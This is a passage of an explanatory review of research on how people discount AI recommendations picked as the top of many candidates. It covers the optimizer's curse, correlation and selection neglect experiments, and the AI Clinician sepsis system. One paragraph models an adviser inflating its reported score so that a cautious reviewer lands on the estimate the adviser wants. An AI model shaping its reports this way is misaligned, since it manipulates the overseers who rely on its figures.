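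Suppose instead that the reviewer knows nothing the AI doesn't, but has skimmed the accounts the AI analysed and guessed 90. Moving halfway to the AI's 125 gives 107.5. If the guess adds nothing to the AI's analysis, the right answer is 112.5, so this time the reviewer has followed the AI too little.

In an online experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues, people predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended to give the algorithm's prediction the same weight each time, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. Trusting the algorithm more or less overall would not have removed this added error, because it came from how people combined the algorithm's predictions with their own.

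Two remedies reduced prediction error. Showing people which information the algorithm used let them tell what they knew that it didn't. This reduced error by 25%, even when people couldn't see how the algorithm used the information. The other remedy, which reduced error by 34%, discouraged averaging and had people depart from the algorithm's prediction only because of private information.

*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* explains why it can help to ask people only for an adjustment based on what they alone know, rather than for a complete forecast. When people make a complete forecast, they reprocess information the algorithm has already used, and they do so inconsistently. Asking only for the adjustment keeps that inconsistency out of the result. The paper proves that the advantage disappears for a perfectly consistent forecaster, and its experiments with students and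 online workers support the theory.

The remedy would need to change before it suited top-ranked recommendations. In the demand experiment, people saw predictions for the products they were asked about, not predictions picked for being the highest. If the reviewer of plan 7 started from the raw score and subtracted 20 for the lost contract, the estimate would be 105, which still contains the entire overstatement of 12.5. If the AI first shrank the score to 112.5, the same adjustment would give the correct 92.5. The advice to change the AI's figure only if you know something it doesn't is therefore good only when the score has already been shrunk.

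### Counting the same evidence twice

A reviewer who reads plan 7 closely may agree that it would save 125, but this agreement adds less if the reviewer relied on the same evidence as the AI. People often overlook shared evidence, an error known as correlation neglect. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a working paper that found this error in radiologists, who also gave the AI too little weight.

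In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model a world with many small pieces of evidence, where a person and an AI each average the pieces they have. The overlap is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. A person with correlation neglect knows how accurate each source is but treats the two as independent.

Suppose the reviewer and the AI are equally accurate, with errors of 10, and both arrive at 125. In the model, the best estimate of plan 7's true value falls as the overlap rises.

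| Share of the AI's evidence the reviewer already had | Best estimate | Estimate with correlation neglect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 116.7 | 116.7 |
| Half | 114.3 | 116.7 |
| All | 112.5 | 116.7 |

The existing reform saves 115, so in the last two cases correlation neglect leads the reviewer to approve a plan they should reject. Selection makes this a particular problem, because if plan 7 ranked first due to an unusually cheap month in the accounts, a reviewer who studies those accounts will find the same month and take it as confirmation.

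Advice can even make a reviewer's estimate worse. In this example, a reviewer working alone would typically misjudge the value of a randomly chosen plan by 7.1. If the reviewer and the AI have all the same evidence, the advice adds nothing new, and double counting raises the typical error to 7.5. If they share half the evidence, the error falls to 6.7 despite the double counting.

Amin and colleagues show that the result also depends on how good the AI is. With low overlap, even a person who ignores the overlap benefits from the advice. With intermediate overlap, a weak AI does harm and a stronger one helps. With high overlap, it is always better to rely on the more accurate of the two alone than to give the person the AI's advice. In all three cases, a sufficiently good AI does better alone than with a person who ignores the overlap.

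The person in this theoretical model gives each source the weight it would deserve if the sources were independent, but participants in experiments usually give advice less weight than that. Underweighting advice could partly offset double counting, though there is no reason to expect the two errors to be the same size.

### Weights on company AI and personal AI

The same problem arises when a reviewer asks one AI system about another's recommendation. Liu and Sinchaisri tested how people combine such advice in a forecasting game with 69 participants, run as part of a university course. Players acted as city managers who forecast figures such as the number of applications to a grant programme. They received recommendations that the researchers had written in advance and attributed to a company AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert.

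| Source | One weight fitted to all rounds | Average of each person's own weight |
|---|---|---|
| Company AI | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

Both columns measure behaviour in the same rounds, but they rank the sources in opposite orders. The experiment therefore provides no good evidence that people trust one source more than another. Everyone also met the sources in the same order and on the same tasks, so differences between tasks could explain any gap.

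For every source, the fitted weight is higher than the weight in the other column. The fitted weight depends more on rounds in which the advice was far from the player's first estimate, so it may be higher because people moved proportionally further when the advice surprised them more. If reviewers do this too, they will give the most weight to the most extreme scores, although those scores should get less weight when errors have heavy tails.

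Liu and Sinchaisri estimated that players who saw recommendations from both AI systems gave a weight of 0.37 to the company's, 0.28 to the personal assistant's and 0.35 to their own first estimate. If a reviewer with these weights starts from 100 and both systems put plan 7 at 125, the reviewer's estimate would be about 116, enough for approval. That is close to the best estimate if each system has a reliability of 0.5 and their errors are independent. If the assistant repeats the company system's analysis, the best estimate is still 112.5.

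Players often went without a second opinion when it took effort to get one. When they had to type a four-character code within ten seconds, they got the personal AI's advice in 51% of rounds. With ten-character codes and limits of eight or ten seconds, the share fell to 25%, partly because many attempts failed. Twenty of the 69 players never got the advice in the ten rounds that required a code.

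### Can general caution replace a proper discount?

If people move only about 40% of the way to any advice, they already discount a top-ranked score heavily. For a reviewer who starts from 100, a weight of 0.4 turns plan 7's 125 into 110, which is slightly too low. Ordinary caution can therefore come close to correcting for the optimizer's curse, even among people who have never heard of it, but this example doesn't show that it does so reliably.

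This argument has some merit. If the errors are independent, a reviewer who happened to use the right weight could ignore the selection process. A constant weight also correctly produces a larger discount when the score is further above average.

But the right weight is the reliability, and a weight people learned from other kinds of advice will match it only by chance. The table shows the typical winner from 16 plans when the AI's errors are larger or smaller. True values have a standard deviation of 10 throughout, and the reviewer starts from 100 and uses a weight of 0.4.

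| Reliability | Typical top score | Average true value of the winner | Reviewer's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 139.5 | 107.9 | 115.8 |
| 0.4 | 127.9 | 111.2 | 111.2 |
| 0.5 | 125.0 | 112.5 | 110.0 |
| 0.8 | 119.7 | 115.8 | 107.9 |

The reviewer is right only when the reliability is 0.4. The typical winner from the least reliable AI appears to be worth 115.8, so the reviewer approves it over the existing reform and the organisation loses about 7. The typical winner from the most reliable AI is worth 115.8, but the reviewer values it at 107.9 and rejects it. General caution makes the reviewer discount every score, but it doesn't help them tell reliable systems from unreliable ones.

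A constant weight also fails when the ideal weight changes with the number of results or the size of the score. If 125 is the best of 16 simulations of plan 7, the ideal weight is about 0.23. With heavy-tailed errors, the ideal weight for a score of 200 is about 0.04, but a reviewer who moved 40% of the way toward that score would value the plan at 140.

The reviewer's first estimate also affects the decision. A reviewer who starts from 110 because the organisation's last few plans went well, and then moves 40% of the way to 125, reaches 116 and approves plan 7. In judge-advisor experiments, people must write down a first estimate before they see the advice. Reviewers often see the score first, which could influence what they think an ordinary plan would save. If it does, the weights from these experiments may make reviewers look more cautious than they are.

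An adviser who knows the reviewer's habits can also adjust the advice to offset them. In Liu and Sinchaisri's model, the adviser chooses the recommendation that will lead the person to the adviser's preferred estimate. If a reviewer starts from 100 and moves 40% of the way toward the advice, an adviser who wants a final estimate of 112.5 would report 131.25. This corrects the reviewer's excessive caution if 112.5 is the true value. An adviser who wanted the reviewer to believe 125 would report 162.5. A fixed discount therefore protects the reviewer only while nobody is adjusting the scores in response to it.

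### Disappointment as a source of aversion

The optimizer's curse might cause some algorithm aversion. This is an inference from the statistics and the forecasting experiments, because none of those experiments had people follow an AI's top-ranked recommendations and then see the results.

In the main example, a plan that scores 125 has a true value below 125 about 96% of the time. A reviewer who takes such scores literally and follows up on the plans will be repeatedly disappointed and may blame the AI, as many financial officers blamed their forecasters for overstated revenues.

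People may also begin with unrealistic expectations of a model's accuracy. In Dietvorst and colleagues' largest study, participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30.4 of the 50 states perfectly, but it ranked only 6.0 perfectly. Participants who had already seen both the model's forecasts and their own still expected it to rank 15.8 perfectly.

Some evidence suggests that people did not lose confidence because the model disappointed them. In a smaller version of the same study, people rated how the model performed relative to their expectations, from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better). Those who had seen its forecasts gave average ratings of 2.99 and 3.11, close to the middle of the scale and not clearly different from the 3.12 given by people who had seen none. They may have lost confidence simply because they saw the model make errors.

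If repeated shortfalls do cause aversion, reviewers could react too strongly or too weakly. The correct response would be to lower the weight on plan 7's score from 1 to 0.5. A reviewer who lowered it to 0 would lose the benefit of the AI's ability to find better plans, since the typical winner is worth 12.5 more than an average plan. Shrinking the scores before anyone sees them would remove the one-sided pattern of shortfalls, because a plan presented as worth 112.5 would beat that figure as often as it missed it.

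## Whether people allow for selection

In most advice experiments, the adviser has only one estimate and reports it, so participants have no reason to ask how it was chosen. Selection neglect means treating selected evidence as a random sample, such as judging a fund company by an advertisement for its best fund. To measure selection neglect, researchers need to give participants evidence that was chosen because it was favourable, and make sure they know how it was chosen.

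### The best of 50 balls

Farina and colleagues tested their model of selective disclosure on 414 students and varied how much evidence the sender could choose from. In each round, the computer picked a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. Both urns contained balls marked A, B, C or D, but in different proportions.

| Urn | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 45% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
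| Yellow | 10% | 20% | 25% | 45% |

A sender sees an urn's colour and N balls drawn from it, and can show a receiver up to K of them. The receiver knows N and K and states the probability that the urn is red. The sender earns more when that probability is high, and the receiver earns more when it is accurate.

An A should count for less as N rises. If the sender has only one ball and shows it, an A is 4.5 times as likely to come from a red urn as from a yellow one, so the probability that the urn is red is 82%. If the sender shows the best of 10 balls, a red urn nearly always supplies an A and a yellow one does so 65% of the time, so the probability is only about 60%. With 50 balls, both urns almost always supply an A, so the probability is 50%, the same as before the receiver saw the ball.

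Receivers lowered their responses to an A when the sender had more balls, but not by enough. Their average response fell from 82% when the sender had one ball to 64% when the sender had 50. The right response with 50 balls was about 55%, according to the paper's regressions. It was above 50% because a minority of senders avoided showing good balls from a yellow urn, even though this cost them money.

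The regressions also compare all messages with the same average grade, counting an A as 4 and a D as 1. The table shows how much the receivers' stated probability fell, in percentage points, compared with when the sender had no spare balls. The ideal change is the best response to what senders actually did. The last column, which is not in the paper, is the actual change divided by the ideal one.

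| Balls shown (K) | Balls available (N) | Actual change | Ideal change | Share of the needed adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −18.7 | −29.2 | 64% |
| 1 | 50 | −17.0 | −25.8 | 66% |
| 3 | 10 | −24.7 | −30.9 | 80% |
| 3 | 50 | −28.2 | −43.1 | 65% |

Receivers therefore made roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of the needed adjustment. The estimates are too imprecise to tell whether the 80% really differs from the others. Receivers did worse at allowing for how many balls an average grade came from. When the sender has ten balls, a given average is better evidence if it comes from three balls than from one. Receivers' responses should have been 17.9 points higher with three, but were only 8.4 points higher.

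Receivers in the experiment had unusually good opportunities to learn. After each round, they saw the urn's colour and every ball the sender had held, and the results come from the last 15 of 30 rounds. In many conditions, receivers became more sceptical as they gained experience. A reviewer who never sees the results that an AI left out might adjust less for selection.

Receivers were even more over-optimistic when the message was unimpressive. If the best of 50 balls is a B, the urn is almost certainly yellow, because 50 balls from a red one would almost always include an A. For each grade lower, receivers' overestimate grew by about 4 points when one ball was shown and about 6 points when three were shown. They apparently thought too little about the better balls the sender would have shown if there had been any. Reviewers could make the same mistake when an AI runs 16 simulations of one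 cost-cutting plan and reports the most favourable. If that result is only 105, the best estimate of the plan's true value is about 90, which is below the 100 that an average plan saves.

### Full correction or none

If people make two-thirds of the needed adjustment on average, everyone might make two-thirds of it, or two-thirds of people might adjust fully and the rest not at all. The difference affects how many reviewers approve the wrong plan. If every reviewer made two-thirds of the right discount for plan 7, they would all value it at about 116.7 and wrongly approve it over the reform that saves 115. If a third of reviewers took the 125 at face value and the others corrected it fully, the average would still be about 116.7, but only a third would approve plan 7.

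Farina and colleagues favour the second explanation. They extend their model so that a fixed share of receivers are sophisticated and respond correctly, and the rest are naive. A naive receiver takes an A to mean an 82% chance of a red urn, however many balls the sender had, and draws no conclusion if the sender shows nothing.

This accounts for two errors. When senders had no spare balls, they could hide evidence but not select it, and receivers who saw nothing overestimated the chance of a red urn by 10 to 15 points. When senders had spare balls, receivers overestimated that chance by 5 to 12 points after a full message. But a model that fits these averages doesn't prove that individuals fall into two groups.

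*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) provides evidence about individuals. Participants in a laboratory in Bonn estimated the average of six numbers, each drawn by a computer from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every remaining number on the side they had guessed, adding others if necessary to make at least three. Participants knew this rule and had to pass a test on it before they started.

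In one task, people who guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100 and had an expected value of 70 each, so the best estimate was (520 + 140) / 6 = 110. The average answer was 119.4, about halfway between the best estimate and the visible average. A control group that also saw two 70s in place of the hidden numbers averaged 109.8, so people could do the task when they saw all the information.

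Participants made about half the needed correction on average, but they differed widely. For 60% of them, the rule that best fitted their answers was either full correction or none. Only 53% followed any rule consistently enough to identify it with confidence, and 87% of those corrected fully or not at all. The other 47% were inconsistent from task to task and made a little under two-thirds of the needed correction on average. The two-group explanation therefore fits about half of the participants well but is of little use for the rest.

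#### Why people neglect what they don't see

Most participants could make the correction. When Enke asked them to estimate the average of ten numbers that were all above 100, or all below it, almost 80% answered correctly. Enke concludes that participants often didn't think of the hidden numbers.

Other versions of the experiment support this. In one, a hint to pay attention to the numbers that the computer didn't show reduced average neglect from 0.50 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 is full correction and 1 is none. In two other versions, the hidden numbers were always 70s if the participant had guessed "above", so the correction was equally easy in both. The visible high numbers were all 130 in one version and a mixture such as 104, 128 and 150 in the other. With the simpler numbers, average neglect was about 0.25 lower and the typical participant showed none. People seem more likely to forget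 missing information when they are busy calculating with what they can see.

Participants who first practiced on six tasks, learning the right answer after each pair, neglected the hidden numbers as much as everyone else. Their feedback included the true average but not the hidden numbers, which may be why they learned less than the receivers who saw all of the sender's balls.

People can also notice selection and still not correct for it. Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, asked people to bet on whether a college graduate or a college dropout was more likely to found a startup worth over $1 billion. Some participants first saw five successful companies with founders who had graduated. Others saw the same five companies with founders who had dropped out, which was possible because each company had at least one founder of each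 kind. Participants had to acknowledge that the examples were biased.

Anyone can find five successful founders of either kind, so the examples should have made almost no difference. But people who saw dropouts were 55 percentage points more likely to bet on a dropout than people who saw graduates. A bet is all or nothing, so a slight change of opinion could reverse it, and someone with no opinion loses nothing by following the examples. This probably doesn't account for the whole difference, because most participants reported medium or high confidence and many wrote causal explanations for their choice.

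### Learning from accepted projects

A reviewer might judge a new plan by how earlier approved plans turned out. In *Everyday econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023) tested what happens when people learn from such a record. In their investment game, a project succeeds if three ten-sided dice total at least 22. An investor sees one of the dice and decides whether to pay €1 for a project that returns €3.40 if it succeeds. A risk-neutral investor should invest only if that die shows 9 or 10.

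Participants knew these rules and could consult a record of other people's projects. The record listed only projects that others had invested in, and those investors had seen a different die. A project was therefore more likely to be in the record if one of its other dice was high.

Suppose the other investors accept any project where their own die shows at least 6. Projects with a 6 on the participant's die succeed 15% of the time overall, but 30% of the time in the record. Since a project breaks even at a success rate of about 29%, the record makes investing look just worthwhile.

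The table shows the share of die values on which people chose to invest in the last five of 20 rounds. Each condition had 48 participants. The last column shows what someone who fully believed the record would do.

| What the record contained | Actual investment | Investment if people believed the record |
|---|---|---|
| All projects | 28% | 20% |
| Projects that others accepted | 36% | 50% |
| Projects accepted by one person and one all-knowing robot | 42% | 58% |
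| Projects accepted by others who saw the same die | 29% | 20% |

The selected record raised investment by 8 points compared with a complete record. If participants had believed it completely, investment would have risen by 30 points, so the record misled them much less than it could have. They also invested too often when the record was complete, which selection neglect can't explain.

The robot in the third condition accepted only projects that would succeed. Adding its decisions made the record look better, so the people learning from it invested more and did worse. For a reviewer of AI recommendations, this suggests that the better earlier reviewers were at rejecting bad plans, the more misleading a record of approved plans is about a plan that nobody has vetted.

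The bias disappeared in the fourth condition, where everyone looked at the same die. With a shared die, other investors accept either all or none of the projects with a given number, apart from inconsistent choices, so the accepted projects with a 9 are close to a random sample of all projects with a 9.

Barron and colleagues ran a second experiment online to measure individuals' beliefs. Each person played the investment game, then made the same decisions twice more with stated odds, once with the correct odds and once with the odds someone would infer by believing the record. In the main condition, 83% of 202 people invested more often in the game than with the correct odds, and 54% invested exactly as often as with the record's odds. After comparing all three sets of decisions, the researchers classified 80% of people as at least partly naive about the selection.

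Some of these people may have misjudged the dice, because participants without a record also invested too often. To check, the researchers lowered the total needed for success from 22 to 17. People without a record then came closer to the right level of investment, but 82% of those with a record still invested more than they did when they had the correct odds. The record therefore probably explains much of the error, but the 80% figure probably overstates how many people neglected selection.

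Using two dice instead of three reduced the neglect but did not eliminate it. Leading questions about the problem made no difference, and neither did an extra table showing how many projects earlier investors had accepted. Enke's hint was more effective, perhaps because his participants only had to remember a few missing numbers and count each one as 70 or 130. In the dice game, someone who notices that projects are missing still has to work out the odds.

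### Approving a project after a favourable test

In *Persuasion Bias in Science*, Degan, Li and Xie (2019) studied a decision more like a reviewer's, because participants had to approve or reject a project. Two bins each held 50 balls of a single colour, which was red or blue with equal probability. The project was worth one point for each red ball, so its value was 0, 50 or 100. A researcher who wanted approval opened one bin. An evaluator saw the colour and either approved the project or kept a fixed sum of 10, 40 or 70 points.

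In the first half of each session, the researcher chose a bin blindly. In the second half, the researcher secretly learned the colour of one bin before choosing. The best strategy was to open that bin if it was red and the other if it was blue, and researchers did this 84% of the time. In a separate session, a computer that always followed this strategy took the researcher's place.

If the researcher chooses blindly, a red bin means the project is worth 75 on average. If the researcher uses inside knowledge, the evaluator sees red whenever at least one bin is red, and the average falls to 66.7. An evaluator who would give up 70 points by approving should therefore approve in the first case and reject in the second. A blue bin means the project is worth 25 on average after a blind choice, but nothing after an informed one, because both bins must then be blue.

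The table covers the two cases in which inside knowledge should reverse the decision. The last two columns show how often evaluators approved.

| Bin colour and fixed sum | How the researcher chose | Right decision | Human researcher | Computer researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, 70 points | Blindly | Approve | 51% | 65% |
| Red, 70 points | With inside knowledge | Reject | 46% | 46% |
| Blue, 10 points | Blindly | Approve | 60% | 88% |
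| Blue, 10 points | With inside knowledge | Reject | 43% | 37% |

Evaluators approved 46% of the projects that had a selected red result and cost 70 points, although a fully rational evaluator would approve none. Selection neglect doesn't explain all of these mistakes, because evaluators also approved only 51% to 65% of the projects they should always have approved. The two options were nearly equal in value, so evaluators lost little by choosing the wrong one.

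The change in approval is a better measure. Approval of these projects should have fallen from 100% to zero once the researcher had inside knowledge. It fell by 19 points when a computer did the selecting and by 5 points when a human did, and the second change could easily be due to chance. Each group had only 18 evaluators, so the exact figures are uncertain. But evaluators reacted too little even to the computer's selection, which suggests that neither uncertainty about the researcher's behaviour nor sympathy for the researcher was the main reason for the weak reaction.

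The results for blue bins match what Farina and colleagues found for unimpressive messages. When a computer looks for a red bin and still shows a blue one, the project is certainly worth nothing. Yet evaluators approved it 37% of the time, giving up 10 points to do so.

Selection sometimes helped the evaluators. Their expected earnings were higher with an informed researcher when the fixed sum was 10 or 40, because the informed choice more often revealed whether the project had any value. Their earnings were lower only when the fixed sum was 70. Researchers gained when the fixed sum was 40 or 70.

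### From selected evidence to a selected plan

In most of these experiments, the selected evidence is about one thing, such as an urn or a pair of bins. Plan 7 is different because the AI chose it from 16 separate plans. If reviewers know the average and spread of such plans and the errors are independent, the number of plans doesn't affect the best estimate, so they can ignore it. Ignoring the number is a mistake in the urn experiment, so that experiment doesn't imply that reviewers would make two-thirds of the right discount for plan 7. None of the five studies shows people the top-scoring plan and varies how many others it beat.

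One version of Enke's experiment comes closer to the reviewer's calculation, even though it involves no selection. Participants estimated the average of eight numbers after seeing four that the computer had picked at random. Each hidden number had an expected value of 100, so the best estimate was halfway between the visible average and 100. Someone who saw 150, 130, 110 and 110, which average 125, should have answered 112.5. The same correction applies to plan 7's score when that score has a reliability of 0.5.

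Many participants gave the visible average instead. Enke found that neglect was about as common as in the version with selection, with no statistically significant difference. So people can fail to discount a high figure simply because they ignore what they knew beforehand, whether or not anyone selected the figure.

This seems to conflict with the advice experiments, in which people typically move only about 40% of the way to the adviser's estimate. The results possibly differ because participants in the advice experiments have already committed to their own estimate and see the advice as someone else's opinion, while in Enke's experiment the numbers are facts and people have less of an opinion to defend. If so, reviewers might discount a score too much when it looks like an adviser's view and too little when it looks like data, though none of these experiments tests that directly.

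The investment game suggests another possible mistake. Suppose a reviewer has seen results only for top-ranked plans, which save 112.5 on average, and assumes that an ordinary plan saves that much. Moving plan 7's score halfway to the average is the right formula, but with the wrong average it gives an estimate of 118.75 instead of 112.5, and the reviewer will approve a plan that is worse than the existing reform.

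An experiment that told reviewers how many candidates an AI had considered would need to specify what else they knew. A reviewer who sees a score of 125 and ignores the words "best of 16" loses no accuracy if they know the average of comparable plans. Their estimate is 4 too high if that average is uncertain by about 10, and nearly 7 too high if the 16 scores are simulations of one plan.

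## Clinical decision support

Some clinical AI systems score many possible treatments and show the doctor only the one with the highest score. Doctors who use these systems have a task closer to the reviewer's than people in experiments with urns and dice do. However, most research on clinical AI concerns single predictions, such as one reading of a mammogram.

### A sepsis treatment chosen from 25

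Sepsis is a severe infection that causes life-threatening organ failure. Intensive-care doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The best doses are uncertain, and doctors' choices vary widely. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes a system, built from the records of 17,083 admissions, that recommends doses of both treatments for each four-hour period.

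The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 states using 48 variables, such as age, vital signs and laboratory results. It divides each drug's dose into five levels, which gives 25 combinations. Survival counts as +100 and death as −100. For each state, the candidates are the combinations that doctors had used often enough. The AI scores each candidate by estimating its average eventual result, and it recommends the one with the highest score.

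The team also chose among 500 versions of the system. They tested each on patients held back from its training and kept the one with the best result, judged by the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. This is sensible because it penalises versions with uncertain results. They then tested the chosen version on 79,073 admissions to other hospitals. The best of 500 results is likely to be inflated by luck, and this second test should remove that overstatement.

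In the new data, the AI's treatment had an estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for what doctors had done. A value of 84.5 implies that at most about 8% of patients would die. Of these patients, 16.4% died in hospital, so to achieve this the AI would have had to cut deaths by at least half.

A reviewer should have doubted this estimate even before looking at the method. Komorowski and colleagues note that new treatments had uniformly failed to reduce sepsis deaths for 10 to 15 years. If the average new treatment has almost no benefit, reviewers should heavily discount an estimate this large unless it is extremely reliable.

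### Judging the AI by patients it never treated

No patient had been treated on the AI's advice, so the team estimated the AI's value from old records using weighted importance sampling, which resembles the weighting that Bansak and colleagues used on the refugee data. According to *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), the method in effect tests the AI on only those records where the treatment given matches its policy.

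The subsample can be tiny, because a patient's weight depends on every decision in the record. If doctors agreed with the AI half the time, independently at each of 14 decisions, only about one patient in 16,000 would match at every decision, or about five of the 79,073. The team softened the rule by treating the AI as if it departed from its recommendation 1% of the time, but a single mismatch still usually cuts a patient's weight to a small fraction.

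The patients who match may also be unusually healthy. For example, a rule that never gives either drug matches only patients who needed neither, so it looks excellent. Jeter and colleagues (2019) found that this "zero-drug" rule usually scored higher than the doctors' real decisions. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) makes a similar point about withholding treatment from critically ill patients, and avoids this kind of evaluation.

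Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), who developed the AI Clinician, replied to Jeter's group in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They accept that the method inflates the zero-drug rule's score but argue that it doesn't inflate the AI's in the same way, because the AI recommends more vasopressors than doctors give. They also note that Jeter's group used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs. These are fair objections to the attempted replication. But an AI can recommend plenty of drugs overall and still get an inflated score from the particular patients whose treatment matched its recommendations.

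#### Rare treatments with lucky results

Another criticism concerns the choice of dose. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) reports a 2019 argument that this type of AI may recommend dangerous treatments for severely ill patients. The usual treatments have consistently poor results in these patients, while rarer ones may have high but noisy estimates.

Suppose 40% of patients in a particular clinical state die whatever treatment they receive. The records contain hundreds of patients who received the usual treatment, so its estimated death rate is close to 40%. They contain only five patients for each of ten rarer treatments. Each rarer treatment has about a one-in-three chance of showing at most one death among its five patients, so the chance that at least one of the ten does is about 98%. The AI will therefore almost always find a treatment that appears to at least halve the death rate.

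Shrinking the estimates toward the average would remove most of this false gain. If the treatments' true death rates averaged 40%, with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, a result based on five patients would have a reliability of about 0.2. An observed rate of 20% should then be adjusted to 36%, which reduces the apparent advantage from 20 points to 4. If doctors avoid the rarer treatments for good reason, and those treatments have an average death rate of 45%, the estimate becomes 40% and the advantage disappears.

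As a precaution, the developers excluded transitions that appeared fewer than five times in the records. They report that more than 5% of doctors had chosen the AI's recommended treatment in 513 of the 750 states, so at most 5% had chosen it in the other 237.

The original paper also reports a less favourable test, in which the team kept the AI's recommendations fixed and varied only their model of how doctors behave. The AI clearly beat the doctors in 66.4% of 500 runs. The team acknowledges that by choosing the version with the highest estimate, they had discarded versions that received low estimates because of such variation.

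In the second set of hospitals, death rates were lowest among patients who received doses close to those the AI recommended, and rose as the gap widened. This is weak evidence that the AI's doses are better, because doctors may give unusual doses to patients who are already dying, which would produce the same pattern even if the dose made no difference.

The developers described the system as nowhere near ready for use as a medical device. TrialX's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* describes a plan to run it in two British hospital trusts without showing doctors the results, and to display its recommendations in a second stage. Similar estimates continue to appear. *ABC’S of AI* discusses a 2025 model for timing vasopressin, another drug for septic shock, whose developers used past records to project a 19% reduction in the odds of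 death.

### Intensive-care doctors and the AI's doses

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) tested how the AI Clinician's real recommendations affected prescriptions by 86 intensive-care doctors. The doctors read patient cases and prescribed doses of two drugs. Depending on the case, they saw no advice, other doctors' doses, the AI's doses, or the AI's doses with a simple explanation.

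In one experiment, doctors who saw an AI's recommended dose prescribed amounts of fluid that differed by an average of 90 ml an hour from those prescribed for the same patients without advice. The difference was 85 ml when the AI's dose came with an explanation, so explaining the advice did not make it more persuasive. Showing doctors what other doctors had prescribed produced a difference of 70 ml, which was not statistically significant. Neither doctors' attitudes to AI nor their years of experience clearly predicted how closely they followed the AI's advice. The experiment can't show whether doctors gave that advice too much weight, because nobody knows the right doses.

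Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, dealt with this by inventing recommendations that most specialists would consider clearly safe or unsafe. Each of the 38 doctors treated six simulated patients in a mock ward with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher acting as the nurse. They prescribed doses, saw doses presented as an AI's and prescribed again. They also said whether they would stop the AI's dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

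Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe advice, but that figure includes cases where doctors asked for a senior opinion. The unsafe doses were extreme, so doctors might catch fewer of the subtler mistakes that a real system makes. When the nurse argued for an unsafe dose, only two doctors, both junior, changed their minds and accepted it.

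Stopping 29% of safe advice could be a problem if most advice is safe. If only 5 recommendations in 100 were unsafe, doctors with these rates would stop about 4 unsafe ones and 28 safe ones. Doctors would probably become less suspicious as they used such a system, but they might then miss more unsafe doses.

#### Moving partway towards a poor recommendation

The most informative experiment on a selected treatment uses a different sepsis system, described in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026). The AI finds the 100 most similar past cases, groups them by which of 12 treatments they received, and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate. Chance can strongly affect which treatment that is. If each treatment had eight cases and a true death rate of 20%, at least one would show no deaths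 about 89% of the time.

On 6,928 new patients, the AI's recommendations had a higher estimated value overall than the doctors' decisions. But this advantage disappeared for two groups of complex cases, patients with abnormal results in many organ systems and patients whose plausible treatments differed widely. The optimizer's curse may explain part of the result for the second group, though these patients are also harder to treat.

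The team then gave 228 critical-care physicians four to six complex cases each. Some physicians saw only the AI's top recommendation, some saw two or three options to consider, and some saw one to three options to avoid. Everyone also decided one case without AI. Five sepsis experts, who hadn't seen the AI's advice, had already rated every possible treatment.

| What physicians saw | Chose a best-rated treatment | If they had always followed the AI |
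|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 47.1% | – |
| The top recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw the top recommendation did much better than the recommendation itself. They also appeared to do better than physicians without AI, but this difference could be due to chance.

The clinicians did not simply ignore bad advice. The share who chose exactly what the AI recommended rose from 8.0% to 26.8% when they could see the recommendation, and the rise was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor. How often they chose a neighbouring treatment, such as the same amount of fluid with one more or one fewer vasopressor, did vary with the quality of the advice. That share appeared to rise from 25.5% to 38.8% when the advice was poor, and fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when it was good.

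Choosing a treatment next to the one the AI recommends resembles giving its advice a weight between 0 and 1. This worked well here partly because, when the AI recommended a poor treatment, the best one was often next to it. If the AI's recommendations had been further from the best treatments, moving partway towards them might have made decisions worse.

### When doctors discount too little

Automation bias means accepting a machine's suggestion despite evidence that it is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested for it by having 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside an AI's suggested ratings, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

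These large drops don't by themselves show that the radiologists would have done better without AI. If 90% of an AI's suggestions were right, inexperienced readers with these accuracy rates would be correct 74% of the time overall. The AI would harm their overall accuracy only if they normally got more than 74% right without it. Even an ideal reader who trusts a reliable system will do worse when it is wrong.

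A newer experiment suggests that training can protect people. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast-imaging reports. Each came with an AI estimate of cancer risk that was either right or at least 33 percentage points off.

| Residents | Right management, correct AI estimate | Right management, wrong AI estimate |
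|---|---|---|
| Early-stage | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced | 90.7% | 89.3% |

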